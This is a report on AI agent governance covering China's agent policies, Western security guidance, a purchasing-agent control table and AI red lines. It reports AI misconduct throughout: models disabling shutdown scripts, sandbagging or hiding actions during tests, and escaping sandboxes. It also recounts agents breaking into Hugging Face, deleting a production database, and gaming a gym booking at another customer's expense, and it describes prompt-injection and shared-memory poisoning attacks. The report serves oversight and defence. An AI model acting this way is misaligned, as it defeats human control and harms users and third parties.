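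Item 6 does not clearly forbid a developer from treating payments as the agent's own decisions. It also does not specify whether the user must authorise each payment or can tick a box once during installation. The user's final say is of little use after an irreversible action, such as a transfer to a fraudster. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act has the same problem. Singapore and several companies have tried to set more specific limits on agents' authority.

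### Detecting, blocking and recovering from bad behaviour

In an item of the Opinions on improving developers' tools, the ministries say they want better tools, such as software that detects abnormal behaviour, so that people can detect, stop and reverse what an agent does wrong. They do not name anyone who must have these tools or set a deadline. Sinocism, a newsletter on China, prints the Chinese text beside an English translation. A Reuters report published in September 2026 by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, makes the wording sound stronger than it is by describing the Opinions as requiring developers to get better at spotting misbehaviour by agents, intervening, stopping it and undoing its effects.

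The passage therefore sets a goal for research and industry, although a later standard could make it a duty. Testing compliance with that duty would require numbers, such as how quickly staff must be able to stop an agent and how much of its work they must be able to undo. A company can have a detection tool and still fail to act on what it finds, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face break-in.

### Sectors with stricter rules

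The Opinions propose two levels of supervision. For "sensitive sectors and key industries", the CAC and the relevant regulators would decide where companies may use agents, and would apply filing requirements, tests and product recalls. For lower-risk uses such as entertainment and office work, the ministries prefer self-assessment, reporting, supervision by platforms and industry self-regulation.

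The Opinions also support mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security. Finance is not on this list, although they promote agents for credit approval and fraud detection. Geopolitechs expects financial agents to face strict testing anyway, which seems likely because China already regulates its banks closely. But the Opinions don't list the "sensitive" sectors, so a company cannot tell from the text alone which level applies to it.

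The EU's AI Act expressly lists hiring as high-risk. The Opinions have no such entry, so if the retailer in the Lyon example were in Shanghai, it would have to wait for regulators to decide how to classify its recruitment agent. Its clearest duties would come from the Personal Information Protection Law, which lets people refuse solely automated decisions that have a major effect on them.

### The claim about 15 July

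The Opinions contain no effective date, no penalties and no power to punish a company for ignoring them. The text therefore does not support some software vendors' summaries, which state that the Opinions became enforceable on 15 July 2026. Under the closing section, the three ministries are to coordinate their work, refine supporting policies and monitor progress. Even the filing and recall measures are to follow existing laws, regulations and standards, so an official who ordered a recall would need a legal basis elsewhere.

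The vendors may have confused the Opinions with the April rules on companion chatbots, which do impose duties. A company that misses a legal deadline could be penalized, but one that has not yet sorted its agent's decisions into three groups has broken no rule in the Opinions. It should probably start sorting them anyway, because regulators have shown what they intend to ask for.

### Loss of control in Framework 3.0

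TC260 prepared the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) under the CAC's guidance and released it on 14 September 2026. The Framework covers AI in general and groups its risks by whether they come from the technology itself, its use or its wider effects on society. It also includes safety guidelines for developers, deployers, operators and users.

Its treatment of loss of control has changed over three years. In the 2024 version, The Standard reports, TC260 said it could not rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself and seek power. The 2025 version described a sudden leap in intelligence before such behaviour and added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". The 2026 version keeps this principle, names runaway agent behaviour as a prominent risk, and calls for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response to ensure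 that AI always remains under human control. President Xi Jinping had used almost the same words about human control in July.

The principle does not specify which meaning of loss of control applies. One part of the Framework refers to agents whose behaviour goes out of control, which is close to the broad definition in the EU's Code of Practice. Another part refers to AI escaping human control as a wider risk to society, which is closer to the narrow definition in the *International AI Safety Report*. A regulator could act on either meaning, but each would require very different safeguards. For example, an hourly limit on an agent's spending may contain an ordinary failure but not a system that can obtain money elsewhere.

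Framework 3.0 also treats several behaviours as present problems. In its section on risks from models themselves, TC260 warns that a model may break rules to finish a task, take system privileges or outside resources without permission, and get round safeguards. It may even deceive evaluators, hide its abilities or refuse users' instructions. A separate box cites industry reports of three kinds of incident:

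- models that received an instruction to shut down, then changed or disabled the shutdown script and carried on working
- models that recognised a test and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable assessment
- models that broke out of an isolated test environment and entered real outside systems to improve their scores.

The third description closely matches the Hugging Face break-in, although the box names no company or model. The box also gives no failure rates or test conditions, so it is evidence of what Chinese officials worry about, but not of how often such behaviour occurs. TC260 usefully concludes from the reports that this behaviour casts doubt on whether people can interrupt a model and whether safety tests are valid.

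### Grading risks and managing agents

Appendix 1 sets out principles for grading risk on five levels, with detailed criteria for each industry to follow, according to OhmyNews. The main text of the Framework bases grades on the setting in which people use the system, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use. This should help regulators avoid treating a meeting-room assistant like a hospital agent. The scale criterion may be a weakness, because a method that gives much weight to the number of users could rate the risk of an internal test too low. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from such a test, before any customer was using them in that form.

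Appendix 2 covers an agent's whole life cycle. An organisation gives each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person approves high-risk operations. When the organisation retires an agent, it withdraws the agent's credentials and clears any processes still running. OhmyNews compares this to managing personnel through hiring, delegation, approval and departure.

The last step is easy to overlook. If a company replaces an agent that pays invoices but leaves the old agent's password active, someone who finds the password could still make payments. Those payments would be recorded under an agent the company thought it had switched off.

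These controls mostly address the misuse of identities and permissions, one of four risks to agents that TC260 describes. The others are faulty planning, compromised tools and corrupted memory. Corrupted memory is particularly hard to control through permissions. Mondaq describes an attacker who plants a false refund policy in a memory that several customer-service agents share. The agents then pay the wrong refunds while staying within their permissions, and a reviewer who sees the same false policy may approve them. The company would need to check where the policy came from to catch the error.

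### Standards and guides in progress

The most important document for companies will be a mandatory national standard on agent safety. China has approved the project, and drafting had begun by September 2026, according to The Standard. Brian Tse, who heads the research group Concordia AI, told Reuters that it would be the first of its kind in the world. Under China's procedure for mandatory standards, technical requirements must be verifiable, so the drafters will have to turn the phrase "always under human control" into requirements that a laboratory or inspector can test, such as a working stop function that the agent cannot alter.

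| Document | Status | Binds companies? |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation Opinions | Issued May 2026 | No, policy document |
| Framework 3.0 | Published September 2026 | No, guidance |
| Mandatory standard on agent safety | Approved project, drafting begun | Only once it takes effect |
| GB/Z 185-2026 series on agent identity | Published | No, guidance |
| TC260 guide on deploying and using agents | Published July 2026 | No, guidance |
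| TC260 guide on agent interaction | Draft | No |

The GB/Z 185-2026 series fits the ministries' plans for an "intelligent internet", in which agents would find and deal with one another. The Opinions propose registration platforms that would record an agent's digital identity, what it can do and who developed it. A reliable identity would help an investigator work out which agent sent a message or made a payment, but the investigator would need a separate record of the user's authorisation to tell whether the agent had permission to do so.

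The deployment guides respond to a more immediate problem. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can install on their own computers, became popular in China faster than companies could secure it. Xinhua reported that the national vulnerability database recorded 111 weaknesses associated with OpenClaw between 14 and 28 April 2026. Another government centre found malicious software in many counterfeit "skill packages", which are add-ons that give the agent new functions.

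TC260 drafted a guide on OpenClaw-type agents, and its July guide on deploying and using agents may be the final version of that draft. Hong Kong's privacy regulator, PCPD (2026), drew on the July guide to write a checklist for organisations and individuals. PCPD advises them to download the agent from official sources, check that the installation file is authentic, choose a suitable way to deploy it and avoid agents with clearly unreasonable security risks. It presents the checklist as general reference, not legal advice. Most of these steps are ordinary computer security, and they would probably prevent more harm today than a rule about superhuman AI.

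A 90-page TC260 research report covers agent failures in more detail, identifying 11 threats across an agent's perception, planning, memory and action, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Most are practical dangers such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. The report's proposed measures include limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which the drafters of the mandatory standard could adopt.

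### What inspectors could check

The best parts of the Chinese approach concern things that leave records. If a logistics company in Shenzhen ran an agent that books lorries and pays drivers, an inspector could ask for the agent's identity, its list of permissions and the approvals for large payments. The inspector could also test whether a retired agent's credentials still work. But the results would depend on which operations the company classed as high-risk. If it required approval only for payments above a million yuan, its records could be perfect even though it had very little oversight of the agent.

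It is much harder to check whether an agent would deceive its evaluators or resist shutdown. In CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes a system that combines companies' self-assessments, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, says in the same report that compliance testing is incomplete. He calls for regular professional testing to detect poisoned training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safety guardrails. Three layers of checking will not help much if they all use the same inadequate test, and they share a weakness if the model can recognise each test and behave well until it ends.

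Many Chinese experts think hard limits can deal with most of the danger. According to Geopolitechs, they consider many American scenarios of runaway agents unrealistic because the agents in them have unlimited resources and permissions. They argue that people can cap an agent's computing power and credit, restrict its access and shut it down. This is a good argument for designing agents around permissions, and it probably holds for most office agents, but it is less convincing for agents that are good at hacking. OpenAI's agents used credentials they found exposed on the internet, and TC260's examples include models that disabled their shutdown scripts. The limits have to be ones the agent can't change or bypass, and an inspector can confirm that only by attacking them.

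Soft rules may nevertheless have more effect in China than elsewhere. In 2023, companies delayed their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI, according to The Standard. A regulator with that much influence over product launches can get companies to follow guidance before any law requires it. But outsiders cannot easily see what the regulator asked for or whether companies did it.

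### The limits set by open-weight models

Chinese developers often release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. This weakens several of the controls in the Opinions. A regulator can order a company to withdraw an online service, but it cannot recall copies of a model from thousands of private computers. TC260 acknowledges that users may remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safety mechanisms, and that its developer cannot update or repair every copy. It also criticises closed models, because their developers alone design the safeguards and outsiders can hardly audit them.

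Open-weight models also have security benefits. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, to analyse the July break-in after more restricted American models proved less useful. But the UK AI Security Institute found in August that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, could escape a test sandbox. Anyone who downloads such a model can run it in a weaker sandbox or without one.

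Open weights do less to weaken controls outside the model. Even if someone has altered the model, a bank can still refuse a payment from an agent without a valid identity, and a hospital can still restrict which records an agent opens. These controls protect the organisations that use them, but they do not stop a criminal from running a modified model on a private server, without a registered identity, and attacking organisations with weaker defences. China's plan for agent identities would therefore be most useful if banks, websites and other services refused unidentified agents, but this could also shut out harmless software and give the registry's operators considerable power.

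China does not appear ready to give up open releases. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in October that the country's new AI export controls were "not the end of open weight". In September it noted a staged release of Z.AI's GLM-5.3. A staged release can give testers time to find dangerous faults before the weights are public, while the developer can still correct every copy.

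## Limiting what an agent is allowed to do

A company can limit an AI agent by giving the model instructions or by restricting the accounts, tools and networks around it. Published guidance relies mainly on restrictions, because people can get a model to ignore its instructions. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) summarises advice to this effect from specialists at the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, and the cloud company AWS. For example, a company's access controls should stop an agent from opening any record that the clerk it works for can't open. AWS has a commercial interest because it sells security tools, but government agencies have reached much the same view.

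Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the country's digital ministry, MDDI, calls it the first comprehensive guide for companies that deploy agents. On 20 May, the regulator IMDA added case studies and advice on multi-agent systems, agents from outside suppliers and automation bias, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Six cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance on 1 May, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026).

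The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) added interim advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. Formal guidance will replace it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. None of this guidance is binding on private companies.

The joint guidance sorts the dangers into five groups:

- privilege risks, when an agent has more access than its task needs
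- design and configuration risks, such as checking permissions only when the agent starts up
- behaviour risks, when an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended
- structural risks, when a fault spreads through connected agents and tools
- accountability risks, when nobody can work out which person or component caused an action.

Restricting access works best against the first two groups. It helps less with behaviour, because an agent can do harm with the access it was meant to have.

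The agencies also differ on how much to delegate to agents. The joint guidance advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, yet it also describes how to approve an agent's high-stakes actions. The most sensible reading is that organisations should start with low-risk tasks while standards mature. Singapore's framework is more accommodating and advises companies to assess and limit the risks of each use. The NCSC starts by asking how much autonomy the task needs.

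### List the agents and their credentials

A company can't restrict an agent it doesn't know about. ASD's *Information security manual September 2026 changes* (2026) recommends a register that records each agent's identifier, owner, business purpose and permissions, the accounts and credentials it uses, and the tools and data it can reach. Under the joint guidance, the company also regularly compares the register with the agents actually running, and its systems block any agent or cryptographic key that isn't listed.

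In earlier advice from May, the NCSC focused on people's responsibilities. It advised companies to decide who owns an agent, who approves its access, who monitors it and who can stop it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

Companies can easily undercount an agent's credentials. In August the NCSC told them to include API keys (passwords for software), SSH keys (used to log in to remote computers), OAuth grants and sessions in which the agent is already logged in. An OAuth grant lets one program act on a user's account in another without having the password. An employee can often create one with a single click, so an agent may gain access to a mailbox without the security team knowing. ASD therefore recommends that only administrators approve such grants for outside software.

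Unlisted AI may make data breaches more expensive. Help Net Security reports that IBM found in 2025 that organisations with a lot of ungoverned AI paid on average $670,000 more per breach. Those organisations may have had weaker security in general, so the figure doesn't show how much a register would save.

### Rate each action

The next step is to rate each of the agent's actions separately, because a person can delete an e-mail the agent has drafted but can't reliably take back one it has sent. The joint guidance recommends classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but leaves each organisation to choose its own scale. Singapore's framework uses similar factors, including whether an agent can only read data or also change it.

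Whether an action can be reversed depends on the surrounding systems as well as the action itself. In April 2026, a coding agent ran into a credential problem and deleted the production database and backups of a company called PocketOS, according to SC Media's *6 ways teams can leverage zero-trust to manage AI agents*. The deletion would have been reversible if the agent had been unable to reach the backups. ASD now recommends backups that nobody can alter during their retention period, stored on infrastructure with a separate login for administrators.

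Rating actions one at a time can miss dangerous combinations. Reading a customer list and sending an e-mail may each look harmless, but an agent that does both can leak the list. Threat modelling, which the NCSC recommends, is better at catching such combinations. It means working out in advance how an attacker or a fault could cause harm through the agent's prompts, tools, networks and services together.

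### Shrink the action space

Once the ratings are done, the company can remove whatever the agent doesn't need. Both the joint guidance and ASD's manual call for the minimum set of tools and permissions. The SANS and AWS specialists want the harness to block every tool call unless a rule allows it. They consider this the most important design choice for agent security. A list of forbidden actions is weaker because its writer has to think of every action to block beforehand.

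ASD's manual also recommends two permission checks for every tool. The user who gives the agent a task must have permission for the action, and the agent must have permission to take that action for that task. Suppose a clerk may view orders but not payments, and an agent may view both. If the clerk asks the agent for a list of payments, the system blocks the request. It also blocks a request from the finance director to close a supplier's account, because that isn't part of the agent's task.

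Checking both the user's and the agent's permissions guards against the confused deputy problem, in which someone with less access tricks a trusted program into acting for them. It protects less when an agent runs on a schedule with no user behind it, because there are only the agent's own permissions to check.

Access to sensitive data, contact with the outside world and exposure to untrusted content are especially dangerous together. An agent with all three may follow a prompt injection (an instruction hidden in a web page or message) and send the data out. The SANS and AWS specialists advise splitting these capabilities between components. ASD recommends treating outside content as untrusted even after filtering, and preventing it from changing permissions or approval rules. Filters alone won't be enough if ASD is right that prompt injection can't be fixed (iTnews, *ASD says prompt injection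 in AI cannot be fixed*).

In July, ASD (2026) warned that a well-built harness running mid-tier models can match the results of the most advanced models in cybersecurity work. A company therefore can't assume that an agent with a less advanced model is safe to give wide access, and it should rate the agent's actions again when the harness changes. ASD has issued separate guidance on how harnesses affect security, governance and operational risk.

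### Decide where a person must approve

Under the joint guidance, designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need a person's approval. The agencies' examples include resetting a system, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. They also want any request to delete logs held until a person has reviewed it. Singapore's framework similarly lists payments, permanent deletion and behaviour that is unusual for the agent. China's three kinds of decision are less useful to a company because they come without examples.

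In September, ASD tightened its manual, which used to recommend that AI applications flag actions the organisation had defined as risky. It now recommends that they require approval before any sensitive or high-impact action. The SANS and AWS specialists add that a high confidence score from the model should never remove the need for approval, which is sensible because a model that has misunderstood its task may be very confident. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency warns in its *Agentic AI addendum introduction* that without clear decision points, an error can spread from one environment to the next.

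The joint guidance would accept approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, but for high-stakes actions it recommends both agreement among agents and a person's approval. Because agents that share a model can fail in the same way, a rule requiring approval from two agents should at least specify that they use different models and see different evidence.

### Give each agent its own identity

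Agents often run under an employee's login because that is the quickest way to set them up, but then nobody can tell from the log whether the employee or the agent made a payment. ASD and the NCSC recommend a distinct identity for every agent, and Singapore's framework would link that identity to a responsible person, department or supervising agent.

The joint guidance sets the most demanding standard. It calls for each agent to have its own cryptographic keys, to prove its identity again before every privileged action, and to receive credentials for a high-impact action only when it needs them. The NCSC recommends short-lived credentials "where possible", which allows for older systems that can't issue them. A stolen password that expires in ten minutes is much less useful to an attacker than one that works for a year, although an agent can do a lot in ten minutes.

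### Isolate it and make sure it stops

Isolation limits the damage when the earlier steps fail. For higher-risk agents, the NCSC recommends a robust sandbox and a network that blocks all connections except those the task requires. It also advises companies to run the model on a separate computer from the one on which the agent acts. The joint guidance adds that agents should have no write access to their logs. The NCSC warns that agents can still find faults in a sandbox, as happened before the Hugging Face break-in.

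Stopping an agent takes more than a button in its own interface. If the company cuts the connection to the model, the agent can't produce new commands, but a program it started earlier may keep running. Staff may therefore also have to revoke its credentials and block its network access. The NCSC's advice covers the network and the link to the model, and specialists at SANS and AWS include credentials and open sessions. In July, ASD (2026) also recommended ways to interrupt or halt agents.

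Even a clean stop can leave work half done. An agent halted between placing an order and recording it may place the order again when it restarts. The joint guidance recommends fail-safe settings and a way to return to an earlier version known to work, but returning to that version does not undo the agent's dealings with outside parties. A company should practise stopping an agent in the middle of a task, and should name someone with the authority to stop it.

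### Where NIST's work stands

NIST, the US standards institute, launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support industry-led standards, open protocols for connecting agents to other software, and research on agents' security and identity. That month, NIST's cybersecurity centre also published a concept paper on identity and requested comments on how companies could identify an agent, record whom it acts for and limit its authority, preferably using existing standards such as OAuth.

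NIST's control overlays could be more useful to auditors, who could check an agent with methods that many American organisations already use. An overlay adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls to one kind of system. In August 2025, NIST proposed a set for AI, including one for single agents and another for systems of several agents. But auditors can't test an agent against a concept paper or a call for comments, and NIST's guidance is voluntary for private companies even when final.

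NIST's October practices on incidents also leave a gap on identity, according to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article by an executive at the security company Mitiga. The practices call for monitoring the model, harness, host computer and network, but not the accounts and access tokens an agent acts through. Mitiga has a commercial interest in the subject, but the criticism is fair for agents that work mainly through other companies' services.

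### Example: a purchasing agent

Suppose a furniture maker wants an agent to buy screws, glue and timber. The agent needs e-mail, a supplier database and a way to pay. The limits below are invented, and a larger company would choose different ones.

| Action | Permission | Spending limit | Approval rule | Log entry | Means of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read e-mail | Purchasing mailbox only | None needed | None | Sender, message, attachments opened | None needed |
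| E-mail a supplier | Addresses in the database | No authority to agree a price | Person approves new addresses and all attachments | Recipient, full text, approver | Send a correction; the original can't be recalled |
| Search suppliers | Read only, bank details hidden | None needed | None | Search and records returned | None needed |
| Change bank details | None; may pass on a request | Not applicable | Employee phones a known number; a second employee makes the change | Both employees, old and new details | Restore the old details; earlier payments may be lost |
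| Place an order | Listed goods from approved suppliers | £500 each, £2,000 a day | Person approves anything above either limit | Goods, price, supplier, reason for order | Cancel, if the supplier's terms allow |
| Pay an invoice | Verified accounts; invoice must match order and delivery | £500 each, £2,000 a day | Person approves anything above either limit | Invoice, order, account, amount, approver | Ask the bank to recall it; success uncertain |
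| Delete records or logs | None | Not applicable | Request held for a person to review | Attempt and the task behind it | Restore from backups outside the agent's reach |

The rule for bank details is the strictest because criminals often pose as a supplier and ask for payment to a new account. ASD recommends that before staff change bank details or make a payment, they confirm who is asking through a method agreed in advance or a separate trusted channel, so replying to the suspicious e-mail would not be enough.

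The payment software has to enforce the spending limits, because a persuasive message may lead the agent to ignore limits that appear only in its instructions. The daily limit also prevents the agent from splitting a £5,000 payment into ten small ones on the same day, although the agent could still spread them over three days. A weekly limit for each supplier would help prevent that. If an attacker took control of the agent and nobody noticed for five working days, the agent could pay at most £10,000 without approval, and only to accounts that staff had already verified.

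This agent has all three capabilities that are dangerous together, so the company would do better to split it into three agents. The first reads e-mail and passes on only an invoice number, an amount and a date. The second places orders, and the third prepares payments but never receives the original messages. A criminal can still send a false amount, but it will not match the order. An instruction hidden in the e-mail has no obvious way to reach the payment agent.

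The joint guidance describes a scenario in which an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finance, e-mail and contracts to save time, and checks its permissions only once. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action comes from a trusted agent.

A strict reader of the same guidance might object that payments are not low-risk. The company could largely answer this objection by having a person release every payment for the first few months. It could then allow small automatic payments if the records are good. This follows the agencies' advice to increase an agent's access and autonomy in stages.

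### People approve without reading

Human approval works only if the person looks at the request. An SC Media opinion column argues that people get tired of clicking "approve" and stop reviewing properly, but it gives no data. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission requests. This suggests that approving becomes the normal response, though it doesn't prove carelessness, because most of those requests may have been harmless.

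An earlier Anthropic study found that new users let the agent work without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work. This suits code that they can correct later, but it is much riskier for payments.

There is also some evidence in favour of human review. According to ICAEW's *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them*, the UK AI Security Institute's report on an incident described human review as critical to limiting the damage. A single incident can't show how often reviewers miss something.

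The number of approval requests probably matters a lot. A manager who receives 200 a day and spends 30 seconds on each needs 100 minutes. If one request in 200 is harmful and the manager catches half of those, a harmful action gets through every other day on average. With only ten requests, the manager could spend ten minutes on each in the same time. This is the best argument for rating actions carefully, since unnecessary requests leave less time for the necessary ones.

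IMDA's May update covers automation bias, and ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, recommends training based on each employee's role. The joint guidance recommends checking agents' reports against system logs and regularly testing whether an agent can get round human approval. An approver who sees only the agent's summary of an invoice may approve a convincing mistake, so the approval screen should show the invoice, order and bank account directly from the company's records.

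None of these documents sets a minimum share of bad requests that reviewers must catch. A company could measure the share its staff catch by adding a few false invoices to the queue each month and counting how many they reject. Without this figure, an auditor can confirm that somebody clicked "approve" but can't tell whether reviewers catch bad requests.

### Permissions pile up

An agent's access tends to grow because a missing permission stops work immediately, while an unnecessary one causes no trouble until something goes wrong. The furniture maker might give its agent access to contracts for one negotiation and forget to revoke it. SC Media cites 53% of organisations as reporting that agents exceed their intended permissions, but doesn't explain how this was measured.

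The most reliable safeguard is to make access expire. The joint guidance recommends permissions that last only as long as the task, with a fresh check on each request. It also forbids agents from changing their own privileges. ASD recommends that staff review OAuth grants at least every six months and revoke unused applications and excessive permissions. Six months is a long time for an agent that makes thousands of requests a day, so the review works better as a backup to expiry than as a replacement.

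### A permitted action with a forbidden purpose

In August 2026, Australian media reported that an AI assistant had changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this, according to Technology Decisions' *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026). The user wanted a place in a class but had not approved this way of getting one. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) treats the case as an example of specification gaming, in which an agent achieves the literal goal but defeats its purpose.

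Access controls struggle with such cases because they check what an agent does, not why. In a similar example from the joint guidance, a malicious employee asks an agent that installs software updates to apply a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions cover the whole file system. The furniture maker's agent could likewise stay within every limit in the table and still order from a worse supplier because that supplier's product description was more persuasive.

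The agencies recommend explicit lists of things the agent must not do, a second agent that checks new tasks against policy, and alerts when an agent's behaviour differs from its stated intentions. These measures may catch careless mistakes but are weaker against deception, because the second agent can misjudge a task's purpose as easily as the first, and an agent's stated intentions may be false.

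Where possible, it is safer to narrow the agent's permissions than to forbid a purpose. The company that updates its software could have let the agent write only to the folders that hold programs, which would have protected the logs. The gym's booking system could have refused early reservations from everyone and let only staff remove customers from a waiting list.

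## Choosing what a red line should prohibit

A company can widen its agent's permissions whenever it likes, but a red line removes that choice. For example, if a treaty forbade states to let an AI system launch nuclear weapons, no general could permit it, however good the reason seemed at the time. Such a strict rule needs to be chosen carefully, because a badly chosen one can block useful software or miss the real danger.

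### Uses, behaviours and capabilities

A red line can prohibit something people do with AI, something a system does, or something a system is able to do. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an open letter published in September 2025, comes with examples of forbidden uses, including social scoring, mass surveillance, systems that pose as human, child sexual abuse material, and weapons that kill without meaningful human control.

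Behaviours and capabilities are easier to confuse. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a forum of leading AI scientists that includes Chinese and American researchers, has rules about both. The rule that no AI system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence" is about behaviour. Another rule, that no system should be able to copy itself without explicit human approval and assistance, is about capability, so a model with that ability would break it even if it never copied itself.

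A single danger, such as biological weapons, can lead to three different rules. A use red line would forbid anyone to design such a weapon with AI. A behavioural red line would require the system to refuse requests for help with the design, even when a user tries to trick it. A capability red line would forbid developers to release a model that could give substantial help, however reliably it refuses. Police can usually enforce a use red line only after somebody has tried to break it. Testers can measure a capability before release, which helps to explain why the international debate concentrates on capabilities.

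Red lines on behaviour can also block uses they were not meant to prevent. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, proposes that agents should be unable to conduct public surveillance even when it would help with a legitimate task. European police who have a court's permission to use live facial recognition would then need a different system.

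Capability lines have other problems. What a model can do depends partly on its harness. Tech Policy Press' *How to say no to the next AI release* cites a study in which a team of agents did 4.3 times better than single agents on a test of finding software weaknesses. A model that passes a test alone could therefore fail it when working in a team. Many dangerous abilities also have good uses, since defenders need the same skill to find and repair weaknesses that attackers use to find them.

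### Grounds for choosing

The most obvious ground for choosing a red line is how bad the harm would be and whether anyone could undo it. The release of a pathogen, unlike a wrong refund, can't be reversed. A second ground is whether an inspector could recognise a breach. A third is whether an exception would ever be right. Engineers copy models every day, so a ban on all copying would be absurd. The scientists' statement forbids only copying without approval.

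Some bad behaviour is too common for a red line. In Help Net Security's *Be a good AI ancestor*, a member of a separate red-lines initiative run by the Global Council for Responsible AI says organisations must prevent agents from exceeding their authorised permissions. The unsanctioned actions in the UK AI Security Institute's tests suggest that agents already do this fairly often. If every overstepped permission crossed a red line, staff would soon stop treating breaches as emergencies. A performance requirement would suit the minor cases better.

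The ratings in the middle two columns below are rough judgements.

| Candidate | Can people undo the harm? | Can an inspector recognise a breach? | Agreement so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | Often, though slowly | Usually, from the operator's records | UNESCO recommendation, 193 states |
| AI posing as human | Often | Yes, from a transcript | Disclosure duty in the EU |
| Child sexual abuse material | No | Yes | Ban in the EU |
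| Weapons without human control | No | Sometimes; "meaningful" control is open to dispute | Non-binding principles, 35 states |
| AI deciding on nuclear launch | No | Hardly; command systems are secret | United States and China, 2024 |
| Self-replication | Perhaps not | Fairly well, from copies and logs | Scientists' statement |
| Seeking power | Perhaps not | Poorly | Scientists' statement |
| Deceiving overseers | Depends on what the system hides | Poorly; successful deception leaves few signs | Scientists' statement |

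The ethical candidates mostly have more official support, but crossing the loss-of-control lines could do more lasting damage. Among the latter, self-replication is probably the best starting point because it leaves evidence. Deception matters because a system that can fool its testers makes every other test result unreliable. The scientists therefore limited their line on deception to systems that consistently mislead designers or regulators about whether they could cross the other lines, so an agent that lies to a customer would not breach it.

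### From the scientists' statement to the Global Call

The Dialogues published their statement in March 2024. It lists five things that no AI system should do or be able to do:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, which includes creating new systems of similar or greater ability
- act to increase its power and influence unduly
- substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions
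- carry out cyberattacks autonomously that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its likelihood or capability of crossing the other four lines.

The scientists wanted developers to prove that their systems would not cross these lines. They also wanted governments to register large models and training runs, and to make access to world markets depend on an international audit of each country's rules. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 came close to the line on cyberattacks. OpenAI's agents attacked without instructions to do so, but whether the losses were "serious" is debatable.

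Two months after the statement, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. The signatories pledged to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". This is weaker than a red line because each company chooses its own threshold and may continue past it with enough safeguards. At the same summit, 27 countries and the EU promised to identify similar risk thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published safety policies by December 2025.

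The Global Call went further by asking governments for an international agreement by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley coordinated it. It began with more than 200 prominent signatories and later passed 300, including 15 winners of Nobel Prizes or the Turing Award and 11 former heads of state and ministers. The AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation.

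The heads of the largest American AI companies did not back the letter calling for global AI red lines when it launched. Jackson (2025), in *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*, noted that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk had each backed an earlier letter on AI risk but not this one, which asks for binding rules.

The Call endorses no specific red line. Its organisers give examples but leave the choice and wording to scientists and diplomats. This probably made the Call easier to sign, but it also postponed the hardest decisions. The Pro-Human AI Declaration was more specific. Its signatories want to prohibit systems that replicate themselves or resist being switched off, as well as AI that exploits children, according to The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026).

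### What governments had agreed by December 2026

By early December 2026, governments had not reached the agreement that the Global Call asked for. They had issued several declarations about keeping AI under control, but no common list of things that AI systems must never do.

The most recent was the Paris Declaration of 9 November. Nine governments signed it (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom), as did nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) commits the signatories to common evaluation methods and better sharing of incident reports. Developers also promise to have ways to shut down the models they control, even during training and internal use.

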